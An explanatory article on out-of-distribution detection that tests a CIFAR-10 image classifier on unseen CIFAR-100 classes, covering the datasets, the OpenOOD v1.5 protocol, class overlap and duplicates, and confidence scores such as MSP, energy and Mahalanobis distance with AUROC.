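# Testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 classes it never saw: what the result shows about confidence on unfamiliar images

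## The two image collections and the question the test asks

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are two collections of small colour photographs, each labelled with the object it shows. Machine learning researchers use them to train and compare image classifiers. In one common test, a researcher trains a neural network to sort photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include cats, ships and trucks, and then runs it on photographs from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, which include leopards, tractors and oranges. The network has no label for any of these, so every answer it gives is wrong. The researcher checks whether the network's confidence is lower for the leopards and tractors than for new photographs of cats and ships.

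The test belongs to a field called out-of-distribution detection. In-distribution (ID) images come from the same classes and the same image source as the classifier's training images, here CIFAR-10. In this test, an out-of-distribution (OOD) image is one whose true class is not among the classifier's training classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the practical need for detection with a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but an ordinary one will label it as some dish.

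### The photographs

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and named them after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 images, 6,000 for each of its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class, according to Krizhevsky's official page for the collection, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Every image measures 32 by 32 pixels, roughly the size of a desktop icon, so a good deal of detail is lost. Each pixel has three colour values, so the classifier's input is 3,072 numbers.

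CIFAR-100 has the same format and total number of images as CIFAR-10, but it has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. The classes are divided into 20 groups of five. One group, the large carnivores, consists of bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf. Others cover trees, furniture, fish, people and food containers, and two cover vehicles. The grouping is informal. For example, it puts mushrooms with fruit and vegetables, although Krizhevsky acknowledges that they are not really vegetables. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 never receives the CIFAR-100 labels. Researchers use them only after the test, to identify which unseen classes the classifier handled poorly.

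CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no class names. The classes within CIFAR-10 don't overlap either. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 does have a pickup truck class. Researchers disagree about class overlap, including whether a network that labels a pickup "truck" has made a mistake worth counting.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of a much larger collection. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman described it in *80 million tiny images* as 79,302,017 pictures from the internet, stored at 32 by 32 pixels and loosely labelled with 75,062 English nouns. Those labels were too unreliable to train on, so paid students relabelled the CIFAR images. In 2020, after critics found racist and sexist labels in the parent collection, its three creators took it offline, apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies,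 as VentureBeat reported in *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry still lists the ten-class set, with a note about the parent's retraction.

The shared parent collection matters for the test because it means that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs differ mainly in what they show. Both sets were gathered from the internet, shrunk by the same process and stored in the same format.

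### What a ten-way classifier puts out

A classifier of this kind first turns the image into a vector of numbers called features. Its last layer then computes ten raw scores from the features, one per class. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and on its own it is hard to interpret, so a formula called softmax converts the ten logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities:

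$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the ten sum to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability. That probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and is the standard measure of the classifier's confidence.

Suppose an image gets a logit of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax gives cat a probability of about 93%, dog about 5%, and the rest about a quarter of a percent each. If the cat logit were 8, the MSP would be 99%. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them become large differences in probability.

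The formula has no option for "none of these". The ten class probabilities must sum to 1, so the MSP cannot fall below 10%, whatever the image shows. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the gaps between them. If all ten logits in the example drop by the same amount, say to −4, −7 and −10, the probabilities do not change. An image that matches "cat" badly and every other class worse can therefore receive the same MSP as an excellent photograph of a cat.

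The classifier doesn't need an eleventh label for the images its designers had in mind, because one of the ten is always right. Yang and colleagues trace this design to what they call the closed-world assumption, that every test image comes from the same distribution as the training images.

### What is left to get right

The CIFAR-100 test uses only classes that the classifier never saw in training. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) numbers the training classes from 1 to $K$ and the unseen classes from $K+1$ to $K+O$, with no class in both sets. Here $K$ is 10 and $O$ is 100. Because the classifier can only choose among its 10 training classes, its accuracy on the unseen classes is always zero, so the test assesses its confidence instead.

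Yang and colleagues define the goal as a model that ideally makes no prediction for a new class. A ten-way classifier always picks one of its ten classes, but its user can set a cut-off and discard any prediction whose MSP falls below it. This works only if the MSP is lower on unseen classes than on familiar ones, and the absolute level matters much less. If leopards got an MSP of 70% and photographs of cats and ships reliably got 99%, a cut-off at 90% would separate the two groups, but no cut-off would help if the cats and ships also got around 70%. Yang and colleagues also require that the detector not reduce the classifier's accuracy on its own classes. A network with low confidence on every image would be useless, even though it would never be overconfident about a leopard.

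This comparative way of asking the question goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed the MSP as a simple baseline for later methods. In one experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it misclassified about 5% of the test images, then gave it photographs of scenes and images of random noise. The average MSP was 72% on the scenes and 77% on the noise. Read literally, an MSP of 77% on a noise image means a 77% chance that the image shows the network's top-scoring class, such as airplane or frog.

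The confidence scores did better as a ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random ID image gets a higher confidence score than a random OOD image, so guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was 95% for the scenes and 97% for the noise. The probabilities were poor estimates of how likely the network was to be right, but they were still good enough to sort familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Later work supports both findings.

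Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a separate network on CIFAR-100 and did not run the test described here, which uses CIFAR-100 images as unseen classes for the CIFAR-10 network. Their scenes and noise were also rather easy to tell apart from the training images. The language experiments in the same paper suggest that confidence scores separate unfamiliar material less well when it is closer to the training material. A program trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text gave its answers an average probability of 93% on weblog text, and the AUROC for separating the two kinds of text was 61%, not far above guessing. For tweets, which are further from newspaper prose, the AUROC was 80%.

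### New content and new appearance

Scenes, noise and leopards are unfamiliar in different ways, which researchers describe with two pairs of terms. The first pair concerns what has changed. A semantic shift is a change in the classes the images show. A covariate shift is a change in how the images look, caused by a different source, resizing or blur, while the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and gives examples from driving. A system that has never learned the category "bicycle" faces a semantic shift when a bicycle appears. The same system faces a covariate shift at night, when the categories are familiar and only the lighting has changed.

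When the appearance of the images changes, a correct label still exists, and people generally want the classifier to find it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines this kind of change, covariate shift, as a change in the inputs that leaves the probability of each label, given the input, the same. When the class is new, none of the classifier's labels is correct, so it should abstain.

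The two axes are hard to separate in practice because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a shift in the classes also shifts the distribution of inputs. Adding tigers, for example, also adds striped textures. A test set can still differ mainly on one axis. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10 but differs in little else, because both come from the same parent collection. Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of small colour images of digits on buildings, differs on both axes, since digits are not among CIFAR-10's ten classes and the pictures do not look like CIFAR-10 pictures.

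That makes CIFAR-100 the more informative of the two. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that existing detectors, though designed to detect semantic shift, relied mostly on covariate shift, and that a simple statistical model of low-level image features could detect covariate shift almost perfectly. A detector can therefore do well on house numbers by responding to the unusual look of the pictures rather than to the new kind of object, but this mostly doesn't work on CIFAR-100.

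Unseen images are called near-OOD if they resemble the training images in content and style, and far-OOD if they do not. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* because they thought near-OOD images were both harder to detect and more common in practice. They argued that a medical imaging system will often receive images of a patient with an unusual combination of diseases, but seldom images from a completely broken sensor.

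They also proposed a way to measure the distance. They trained five networks on a combination of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), scene photographs and random noise, with 486 classes in total. They then counted how often the networks mistook an outside image for one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes even after learning the correct label. The rate was about 9% for CIFAR-100 images and about 0.03% for house numbers.

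The 9% average covers a wide spread, with leopards at roughly 15% and oak trees at about half a percent. When Winkens and colleagues grouped all the classes by how often the networks confused them, apples and oranges landed closer to the house numbers than to the other CIFAR classes. They therefore labeled the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair "near and far" and reserved plain "far" for SVHN. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a shared benchmark that many papers now follow, lists all of CIFAR-100 as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, as does a later survey, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025). That label fairly describes the collection, but it doesn't mean that all hundred classes are hard, because a single score for CIFAR-100 averages over classes as different as leopards and oranges.

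The hard images are hard for people too. Fort and colleagues looked at a random mixture of images from both collections and tried to pick out those that belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They scored an AUROC of 96%, which they offer as a rough estimate and not as the best a person could do. The score gives some idea of how ambiguous images of 32 by 32 pixels can be. Their paper deals mainly with the reverse test, in which a network learns the hundred CIFAR-100 classes and CIFAR-10 supplies the unseen images. That test is harder for most networks, and published figures for the two are easy to mix up.

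Researchers already considered the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair a common benchmark when Winkens and colleagues wrote, but it was not typical. *OpenOOD v1.5* notes that most OOD sets in the earlier literature fall into the far category. The pair has since become an established near-OOD test. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains on CIFAR-10 and uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced-size set of 200 classes from the photograph collection ImageNet, as its near-OOD sets. Its four far-OOD sets are house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenes.

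## How the class sets are chosen, split and checked

Two research groups can both report an AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 after running different tests. One may have tuned its detector on different images, dropped some images from the test, or averaged the result with results on other test sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* compared the evaluation settings of more than 100 recent papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern, so its benchmark fixes these choices in advance.

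### The protocol in order

The classifier is a ResNet-18, a common and fairly small type of network. It trains on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 100 passes. The benchmark's team trains three such networks from scratch and reports the average result and its spread, because networks trained the same way still differ slightly.

Next, the team splits the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into 1,000 for tuning and 9,000 for the final score. Tuning also requires OOD images, so the team uses 1,000 from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet (TIN), which it keeps out of the test. If a detector has adjustable settings, the team runs it on both sets of tuning images once per setting and uses the setting with the highest AUROC in the test. The team also uses the tuning images to choose among copies of the network saved during training, so these images have some influence even on the MSP, which has no settings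 to adjust.

Finally, the detector scores the remaining 9,000 CIFAR-10 images and the images in each OOD test set. Each OOD set gets its own AUROC against the same 9,000 images.

| Use | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images | none |
| Tuning | 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images | 1,000 images from 20 TIN classes |
| Near-OOD test | 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images | CIFAR-100; the other TIN classes, minus 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR-10 |

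The near-OOD score in the benchmark's main results is the average of the CIFAR-100 and TIN scores, so it is not directly comparable with a CIFAR-100 score from another paper. The CIFAR-100 score alone is in the separate results for each set.

### Keeping the tuning images out of the test

Earlier researchers often tuned on the same OOD images they later tested on. The well-known detector ODIN, for example, divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters each image before scoring it, and its user has to choose the constant and the size of the alteration. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, followed ODIN's original procedure and searched for the best pair of values separately for every combination of training set and OOD set.

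Tuning a detector on the same unfamiliar images used to test it inflates the result in two ways. First, the best of many settings owes part of its score to luck, although this effect is small with thousands of test images. The second and larger problem is that the chosen setting suits those particular images. If many of the unseen objects in a test set happen to stand against plain backgrounds, a setting that makes the detector sensitive to plain backgrounds will look excellent, but the gain will vanish when an unfamiliar object appears against a different background. In real use, nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar images in advance to tune on.

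Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, made this objection to ODIN and ran it with one fixed pair of values throughout. *OpenOOD v1.5* allows tuning but requires that the tuning classes and the test classes not overlap. It applies the same rule to methods that train on extra OOD images, which the benchmark's first version did not do.

The 20 tuning classes and the TIN test classes come from the same collection and were shrunk the same way, so a setting that reacts to the look of TIN pictures could still help on the TIN test. The CIFAR-100 score is less affected by this problem because its images come from a different collection.

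### Why a shared image source matters

Image collections differ in where their makers searched, how they cropped the images and how they compressed the files, and a detector can pick up on these differences. Ahmed and Courville worried that progress on the usual benchmarks might consist of getting better at telling collections apart, and they found that very trivial methods did reasonably well on those benchmarks. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out two formerly popular OOD sets, resized versions of TIN and of a scene collection called LSUN, because resizing had left obvious artefacts that made detection trivial.

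Ahmed and Courville's deeper complaint is that users want a classifier to work despite covariate shift, but rewarding a detector for flagging images from a different camera teaches it to reject images the classifier should handle.

CIFAR-100 largely avoids the problem because it shares a parent collection with CIFAR-10. *OpenOOD v1.5* also includes at least one near-OOD set from the same source as the training images in each of its other benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is the only such set, since TIN comes from a different source.

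The two CIFAR sets match closely but not exactly. Barz and Denzler, in *Do we train on test data?*, concluded that CIFAR-100's labellers followed looser rules. CIFAR-100 contains some line drawings and cartoons, and some pictures with several objects of the same kind, all of which the CIFAR-10 rules excluded. A detector that lowers its confidence on a cartoon lobster may be responding to the cartoon style rather than the unfamiliar class, and the AUROC does not distinguish between the two.

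### Splitting a single collection instead

Taking the familiar and unfamiliar classes from one collection removes even this difference. For example, a researcher can train a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and use images from the other four as OOD images. *OpenOOD v1.5* traces this design to a 2018 paper by Neal and colleagues. The design became standard in open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with nearly the same goal but a separate literature. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, included a six-and-four split of CIFAR-10, with results averaged over five different choices of the six classes, and a fifty-and-fifty split of CIFAR-100.

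Ahmed and Courville went further and held out one class at a time. They trained ten kinds of classifier, each missing one CIFAR-10 class, and tested whether the MSP would drop on images of the missing class. Each experiment ran three times. Because the missing class supplies only a tenth of the test images, they scored the results with average precision instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar. Average precision starts with the most suspicious image, works down the list and averages the precision along the way:

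$$\text{average precision} = \sum_k \text{precision}_k \,(\text{recall}_k - \text{recall}_{k-1})$$

Recall is the share of the unfamiliar images flagged so far. A random ordering would score about 10% here, and a perfect one 100%.

The average over the ten classes was 35%. Deer scored highest at 49%, followed by bird (47%), airplane (43%), frog (41%), cat (38%) and horse (36%). Ship, truck and dog scored between 25% and 28%. Automobile scored 14%, barely above chance. All of these classifiers were about 96% accurate on the nine classes they had learned, so ordinary accuracy did not reflect the differences.

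The automobile result was probably poor because the network could still classify automobiles as trucks. But a network trained on automobiles and not trucks scored 27% on trucks, about twice as high. Similarly, a network trained on cats and not dogs was worse at detecting dogs than a network trained on dogs and not cats was at detecting cats.

Ahmed and Courville concluded that researchers should not rely on one fixed choice of unseen classes, since the choice itself may favour some methods. Their own results, which ranged from 14% to 49%, support this. The same concern applies to CIFAR-100, which is one fixed choice of a hundred classes. Krizhevsky's class list has 45 classes of animals, 10 of vehicles and 5 of people. The other 40 are plants, food, household objects, buildings and scenery, which are not obviously related to any of CIFAR-10's six animal and four vehicle classes. A collection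 with more vehicles and fewer flowers would presumably give a lower AUROC for the same network.

Splitting one collection also has drawbacks. Each split needs its own network, and none of these networks is the standard ten-class classifier that other researchers have trained and measured. *OpenOOD v1.5* objects mainly to the loss of scale, because six classes against four is a much smaller problem than most real ones. Testing against CIFAR-100 keeps the ten-class network and supplies a hundred kinds of unfamiliar object, but the labelling rules differ slightly and the researcher has to check whether the two sets of classes overlap. Overlap is barely a concern in the hold-out design, because the makers of CIFAR-10 kept its ten classes separate from the start.

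### Whether the two sets share classes

*OpenOOD v1.5* offers a formal definition of OOD that shows where the difficulty lies. It deals with pairs, each consisting of an image and its correct label. One distribution of pairs is OOD relative to another if, for every number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $R$ of pairs such that

$$P_{\text{OOD}}(R) > \delta \quad \text{while} \quad P_{\text{ID}}(R) = 0$$

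This means that practically all of the OOD pairs lie where there are no ID pairs. (The original wording makes the ID probability smaller than any positive number, so it must be zero.) Two collections with no labels in common always satisfy this, because $R$ can be the set of all pairs with a CIFAR-100 label. The separation then depends on whether the labels are correct. A picture labelled "pickup truck" is a problem only if "truck" would have been an equally correct label.

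CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were intended to have mutually exclusive classes, and their creators suggested using CIFAR-100 images as negative examples for CIFAR-10. But Shalev and colleagues wrote that the datasets share classes "such as truck". They inferred that 1% of CIFAR-100 images are in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier and that 10% of CIFAR-10 images are in-distribution for a CIFAR-100 classifier. They used this overlap to explain why their method did worse than competing methods when CIFAR-100 was the training set and CIFAR-10 supplied the unfamiliar images.

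The class definitions contradict the claim, since the only truck class in CIFAR-100 is the pickup truck, which Krizhevsky excludes from CIFAR-10's "truck". The 1% comes from treating a whole class as shared because of its name, not from counting images.

Many people would still call a pickup a truck, and a network that has seen only large trucks and ordinary cars cannot learn that the dataset leaves out pickups. Whether confidently labeling a pickup "truck" counts as a failure depends on whether the user cares about Krizhevsky's definition or everyday usage.

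The answer hardly affects the overall score. Each CIFAR-100 class supplies 1% of the images, so the AUROC for the whole set is the average of the AUROCs for its hundred classes. Suppose the other 99 classes average 90%. If the network's scores did not distinguish pickups from CIFAR-10 images at all, the AUROC for pickups would be 50% and the overall figure would be 89.6%. Even if every pickup scored as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 image, the overall figure would be 89.1%.

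Pickups are the clearest boundary case, but there are others. Lions, tigers and leopards are cats in the zoological sense, and buses and streetcars are large, boxy road vehicles, as many trucks are. The labelling rule for both collections required a class name that people would be likely to give if asked what the picture shows. By that rule, "cat" is a wrong answer for a leopard. A user who would accept "cat" there could reasonably say that the test is too strict, and this objection would affect several classes.

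### Stray images and wrong labels

Even when the classes are separate, individual pictures in the unseen set can show objects from the training classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, distinguish two kinds of contamination, using examples from larger OOD benchmarks built around ImageNet. In categorical contamination, an unseen class is the same as a training class or part of one, as when "hayfield" overlaps with "hay". In incidental contamination, the classes are separate but a picture also contains an object from a training class, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky.

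The pickup dispute is about whether a whole CIFAR-100 class overlaps with a CIFAR-10 class. Individual pictures might well overlap too, if an airplane, a ship or a car appears in a CIFAR-100 picture of a cloud, the sea or a road. Such pictures are probably rare, partly because the CIFAR-10 labelling rules asked for a single prominent object, though Barz and Denzler found that the CIFAR-100 labellers relaxed them. Also, an airplane in the background of a picture 32 pixels wide may be only a few grey pixels.

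CIFAR-10 also contains mislabelled images. Fort and colleagues looked at the worst mistakes of a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unseen set. The two CIFAR-10 test images that the network scored as most familiar had wrong labels. One was a fox labelled "cat" and the other a kangaroo labelled "deer". Foxes and kangaroos are both CIFAR-100 classes, so the network was correct to score these images as familiar. The next images were cars and trucks that the network classified as buses and streetcars, and Fort and colleagues thought a person might also hesitate over these.

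In the test with CIFAR-10 as the training set, the same fox counts as an ID image. A network that gives it low confidence scores slightly lower, even though low confidence is a sensible response. Two images in 10,000 make no visible difference to an AUROC, but they show why the few most extreme errors in such a test are worth checking before anyone draws conclusions from them.

TIN has a much more serious overlap with CIFAR-10. Ahmed and Courville pointed out that it contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* removes 1,203 TIN images for this reason. The first version of the benchmark gives the number as 1,207, citing the same earlier study. Either figure is about 12% of the 10,000 TIN test images. By the same arithmetic as for the pickups, leaving them in could lower a true AUROC of 90% to about 85%, and it would penalise a network for correctly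 recognising CIFAR-10 classes such as dogs. The protocol lists no such removals from CIFAR-100.

The first version also removed 2,502 TIN images when CIFAR-100 was the training set, because they overlapped with CIFAR-100's classes. So about a quarter of TIN shows the same kinds of object as CIFAR-100. The two near-OOD sets are not fully independent, so good results on both are somewhat weaker evidence for a detector than they seem.

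Krumpl and colleagues list contamination, low resolution and limited diversity as weaknesses of small benchmarks such as CIFAR. In response, they collected 3.1 million images of objects from 444 classes, photographed in free fall inside an industrial sorting machine. They ran one class of material through the machine at a time and cleaned it between runs, so they know what each picture shows. That level of control is impossible with pictures gathered from the internet. But their objects are mostly grains, nuts, beans and other foods against a plain blue background, so the images are less varied than CIFAR's.

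### Duplicates within each collection

A separate fault is that some test images repeat training images from the same collection. Barz and Denzler reported such duplicates for 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images. They trained a small network and used its features to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then checked the pairs by eye, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. Most of the matches were near-duplicates, meaning the same photograph shifted, stretched or changed in colour.

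Barz and Denzler found that 286 CIFAR-10 test images had a match in the training set and another 39 were duplicates within the test set. For CIFAR-100 the numbers were 891 and 104. The overlap between test and training images is therefore about 2.9% for CIFAR-10 and 8.9% for CIFAR-100, slightly lower than the published percentages, which also include duplicates within the test sets. Other researchers had separately put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%, so the estimate depends on how similar two images must be to count as a match.

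Duplicates inflate accuracy, because a network can memorize pictures it saw in training. One network in Barz and Denzler's study made no errors on the duplicated CIFAR-10 test images, compared with an error rate of about 5% on the full test set. When they replaced the duplicates with new pictures from the parent collection, the average error rate across six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100.

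The larger of these problems has almost no effect on the OOD test. A CIFAR-10 classifier never trains on CIFAR-100, so it cannot have memorized the CIFAR-100 training images that some test images resemble. The 104 repeats within the CIFAR-100 test set only mean that a few pictures count twice.

The CIFAR-10 duplicates probably inflate the AUROC slightly, because the network has in effect already trained on these ID test images and is likely to be more confident about them than about new photographs. If the 2.9% of images that are duplicates scored 100% instead of 90%, the overall figure would rise by about 0.3 points. Some published methods differ by no more than this. Researchers can remove the effect by using the cleaned test set that Barz and Denzler released.

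It would be much worse if a CIFAR-10 training image appeared in the CIFAR-100 test set under another label. Barz and Denzler state that the two collections share no classes or images. This statement describes how the sets were made. Their search did not test it, because it compared each test set only with its own collection.

### How well people do

Unclear class boundaries and blurry pictures may limit how high a score is possible. One reference point is the AUROC of about 96% that Fort and colleagues scored when they sorted the images themselves. Their program showed 20 images at a time, drawn with equal probability from the two test sets, and they clicked the ones they thought belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. They sorted 3,780 images in three sessions in April 2021, with AUROCs of 96.1%, 95.7% and 96.0% and a weighted average of 95.9%.

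The answers were only yes or no, which makes the figure easy to interpret. When an ID image and an OOD image get the same answer, the pair counts as half, and the AUROC works out as the average of two rates:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of ID images accepted} + \text{share of OOD images rejected}\right)$$

An AUROC of 95.9% therefore means that about 4% of the answers were wrong, or roughly 150 images over the three sessions.

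The 96% figure is not a ceiling, because a person who could answer "probably" or "not sure" would place the doubtful images in the middle of the ranking and most likely get a higher AUROC with the same eyesight. Networks already have this advantage because their confidence is a continuous number. The participants also had only the class names and no training examples. Someone who had not read Krizhevsky's definitions could easily accept a pickup as a truck, and a short briefing would prevent that mistake.

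The strongest evidence against a ceiling at 96% comes from Fort and colleagues' own experiments. Some networks that were first trained on a much larger image collection scored above 97% on these two test sets, so any limit the ambiguous pictures impose must be above 97%.

The trial is more useful as a check on the labels. If the two collections overlapped heavily, or if most of the pictures were unrecognisable at 32 by 32 pixels, nobody could have sorted 96% of them correctly. The trial was small and run by people who knew the datasets well, so it is weak evidence of how the general public would do.

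### The 2026 leakage audit

A final kind of fault is that a supposedly unseen class was in the training data. In July 2026, Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, published a method for finding such leaks in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. Balachandran had tested a detector on a collection of scanned documents and got an AUROC of 32.6%. This is worse than guessing, which means the detector tended to rank the "unseen" documents as more familiar than the familiar ones.

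The cause was a mistake in the setup. The network had been trained on memos, the class that was meant to be unseen. The memo training examples were also in the reference set that the detector used to decide what was normal. The detector therefore correctly classified memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, retrained the network and repeated the test, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

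The proposed check compares two ways of separating the suspect class from the rest. One is a simple classifier that receives labelled examples of both groups. The other is a pair of ordinary detectors that receive only ID images and measure how far a new image lies from them in the network's features. If a class has leaked, the network has learned to tell it apart, so the classifier separates it almost perfectly, while the detectors fail because they treat the class as normal. The check flags the class when the classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 95% and the better detector stays below 65%.

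Balachandran tested the check on four networks, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100, with planted leaks. It caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Both misses involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat". In the most convincing comparison, which used the same networks and classes, the better detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% when the class was in the reference set, and between 81% and 100% after Balachandran removed it. The 52 cases all came from the same four networks, so they are not independent.

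Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairs of datasets, testing each of the four networks against six other image collections. The check raised one alarm, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unseen set. The values, 95.3% and 63.5%, were both just past the thresholds, and the check raised no alarm for the other CIFAR-100 network on the same pair. Balachandran attributed the alarm to the difficulty of that pair, since CIFAR-100's narrower classes cover much of what CIFAR-10 shows. The check raised no alarm for either network trained on CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 was the unseen set.

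This is reassuring but unsurprising, because when the training images and the unseen images come from separate collections, a trained class can end up among the unseen ones only if someone adds it. The risk is greater in designs that split a single collection, because it is easy to forget to remove the held-out class from the training data.

The audit also cannot settle the argument over pickup trucks. One of the six collections was STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Most of its pictures have a correct CIFAR-10 label and so are not OOD in the sense used here, yet the audit flagged no problem on either CIFAR-10 network. It can detect training data that has leaked into the test, but not different photographs of the same kinds of object. Finding that overlap requires reading the class definitions and looking at the pictures.

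## How confidence is scored and what the scores leave out

The CIFAR-100 test requires one confidence score for each image. The MSP is the usual choice, but researchers can also use other quantities the network computes, which may rank the same images differently. They then reduce thousands of scores to one or two summary figures. Most of these figures depend only on how the scores rank the images and don't measure how high the network's confidence was.

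### Scores computed from the logits

Four common scores use only the ten logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$. For each of them, a higher value means that the image looks more familiar. The first is the MSP. The second divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, as ODIN does. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call this constant the temperature, $T$:

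$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A larger $T$ pulls the ten probabilities closer together without changing which class has the highest one, but it can change which of two images gets the higher score. Suppose image A has logits of 6, 3 and eight zeros, and image B has logits of 8, 6 and eight zeros. At $T = 1$, A scores 93% and B scores 88%, because B's top two logits are closer together. At $T = 1000$, which Liang and colleagues used, A scores 10.05% and B scores 10.07%. At very high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average of all ten, so a high second logit matters much less.

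ODIN slightly shifts every pixel in each image in the direction that raises the top probability. Liang and colleagues argue that this can raise the score more for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution images.

The other two scores leave out the normalisation step of softmax:

$$\text{maximum logit} = \max_i z_i \qquad\qquad \text{energy score} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}$$

Many papers define energy with the opposite sign, so that low energy indicates a familiar image. The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. For image A, this is 6 − 6.07 = −0.07, which gives an MSP of 93%. The maximum logit and the energy score both keep the overall level of the logits, which the MSP discards. If all ten of A's logits drop by 10, the maximum logit falls from 6 to −4 and the energy score from 6.07 to −3.93, but the MSP stays at 93%.

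### Scores computed from the features

The remaining scores ignore the logits and compare the image's feature vector $h$ with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a cloud of points with its own centre $\mu_c$ and a shape, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, that all ten classes share:

$$d_c(h) = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The score is the negative distance to the nearest class centre, so images near a centre score high. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count more in directions where training images of the same class hardly vary.

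The relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more cloud to all the training images together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$d_c^{\text{rel}}(h) = d_c(h) - d_0(h)$$

An in-distribution photograph may be unusual for reasons unrelated to its class, such as lighting. It then lies far from every class centre and from the overall centre, so subtracting the distance to the overall centre removes much of what the distances share.

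The nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from $h$ to the $k$-th closest training image, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. If the cat photographs formed two separate groups, say faces and whole bodies, the class centre would lie in the empty space between them. An image there would look like a typical cat by Mahalanobis distance but unfamiliar by the nearest-neighbour score. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the closest one keeps a single odd training image from making an unfamiliar picture look familiar.

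Feature scores require training data as well as the trained classifier. The Mahalanobis scores require a pass through the training images to estimate the centres and covariances, and the nearest-neighbour score requires storing the training features. *OpenOOD v1.5* warns that stored features can expose a system to privacy attacks and that nearest-neighbour search can be far slower than computing the MSP.

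### AUROC and AUPR on eight images

Whichever score the researcher picks, the usual next step is to compute an AUROC. Suppose a network gives these confidences to four images from each collection:

| Images | Confidences |
|---|---|
| ID (CIFAR-10) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.60 |
| OOD (CIFAR-100) | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |

There are 16 ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The ID images at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 each score higher than all four OOD images, which accounts for 12 pairs. The ID image at 0.60 scores higher than only the OOD image at 0.40, which brings the total to 13. The AUROC is 13/16, or 81%.

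AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which describes an equivalent way to calculate it. The researcher moves a cut-off through all possible values, plots the share of positives correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged, and measures the area under the curve. The AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD images are the positives.

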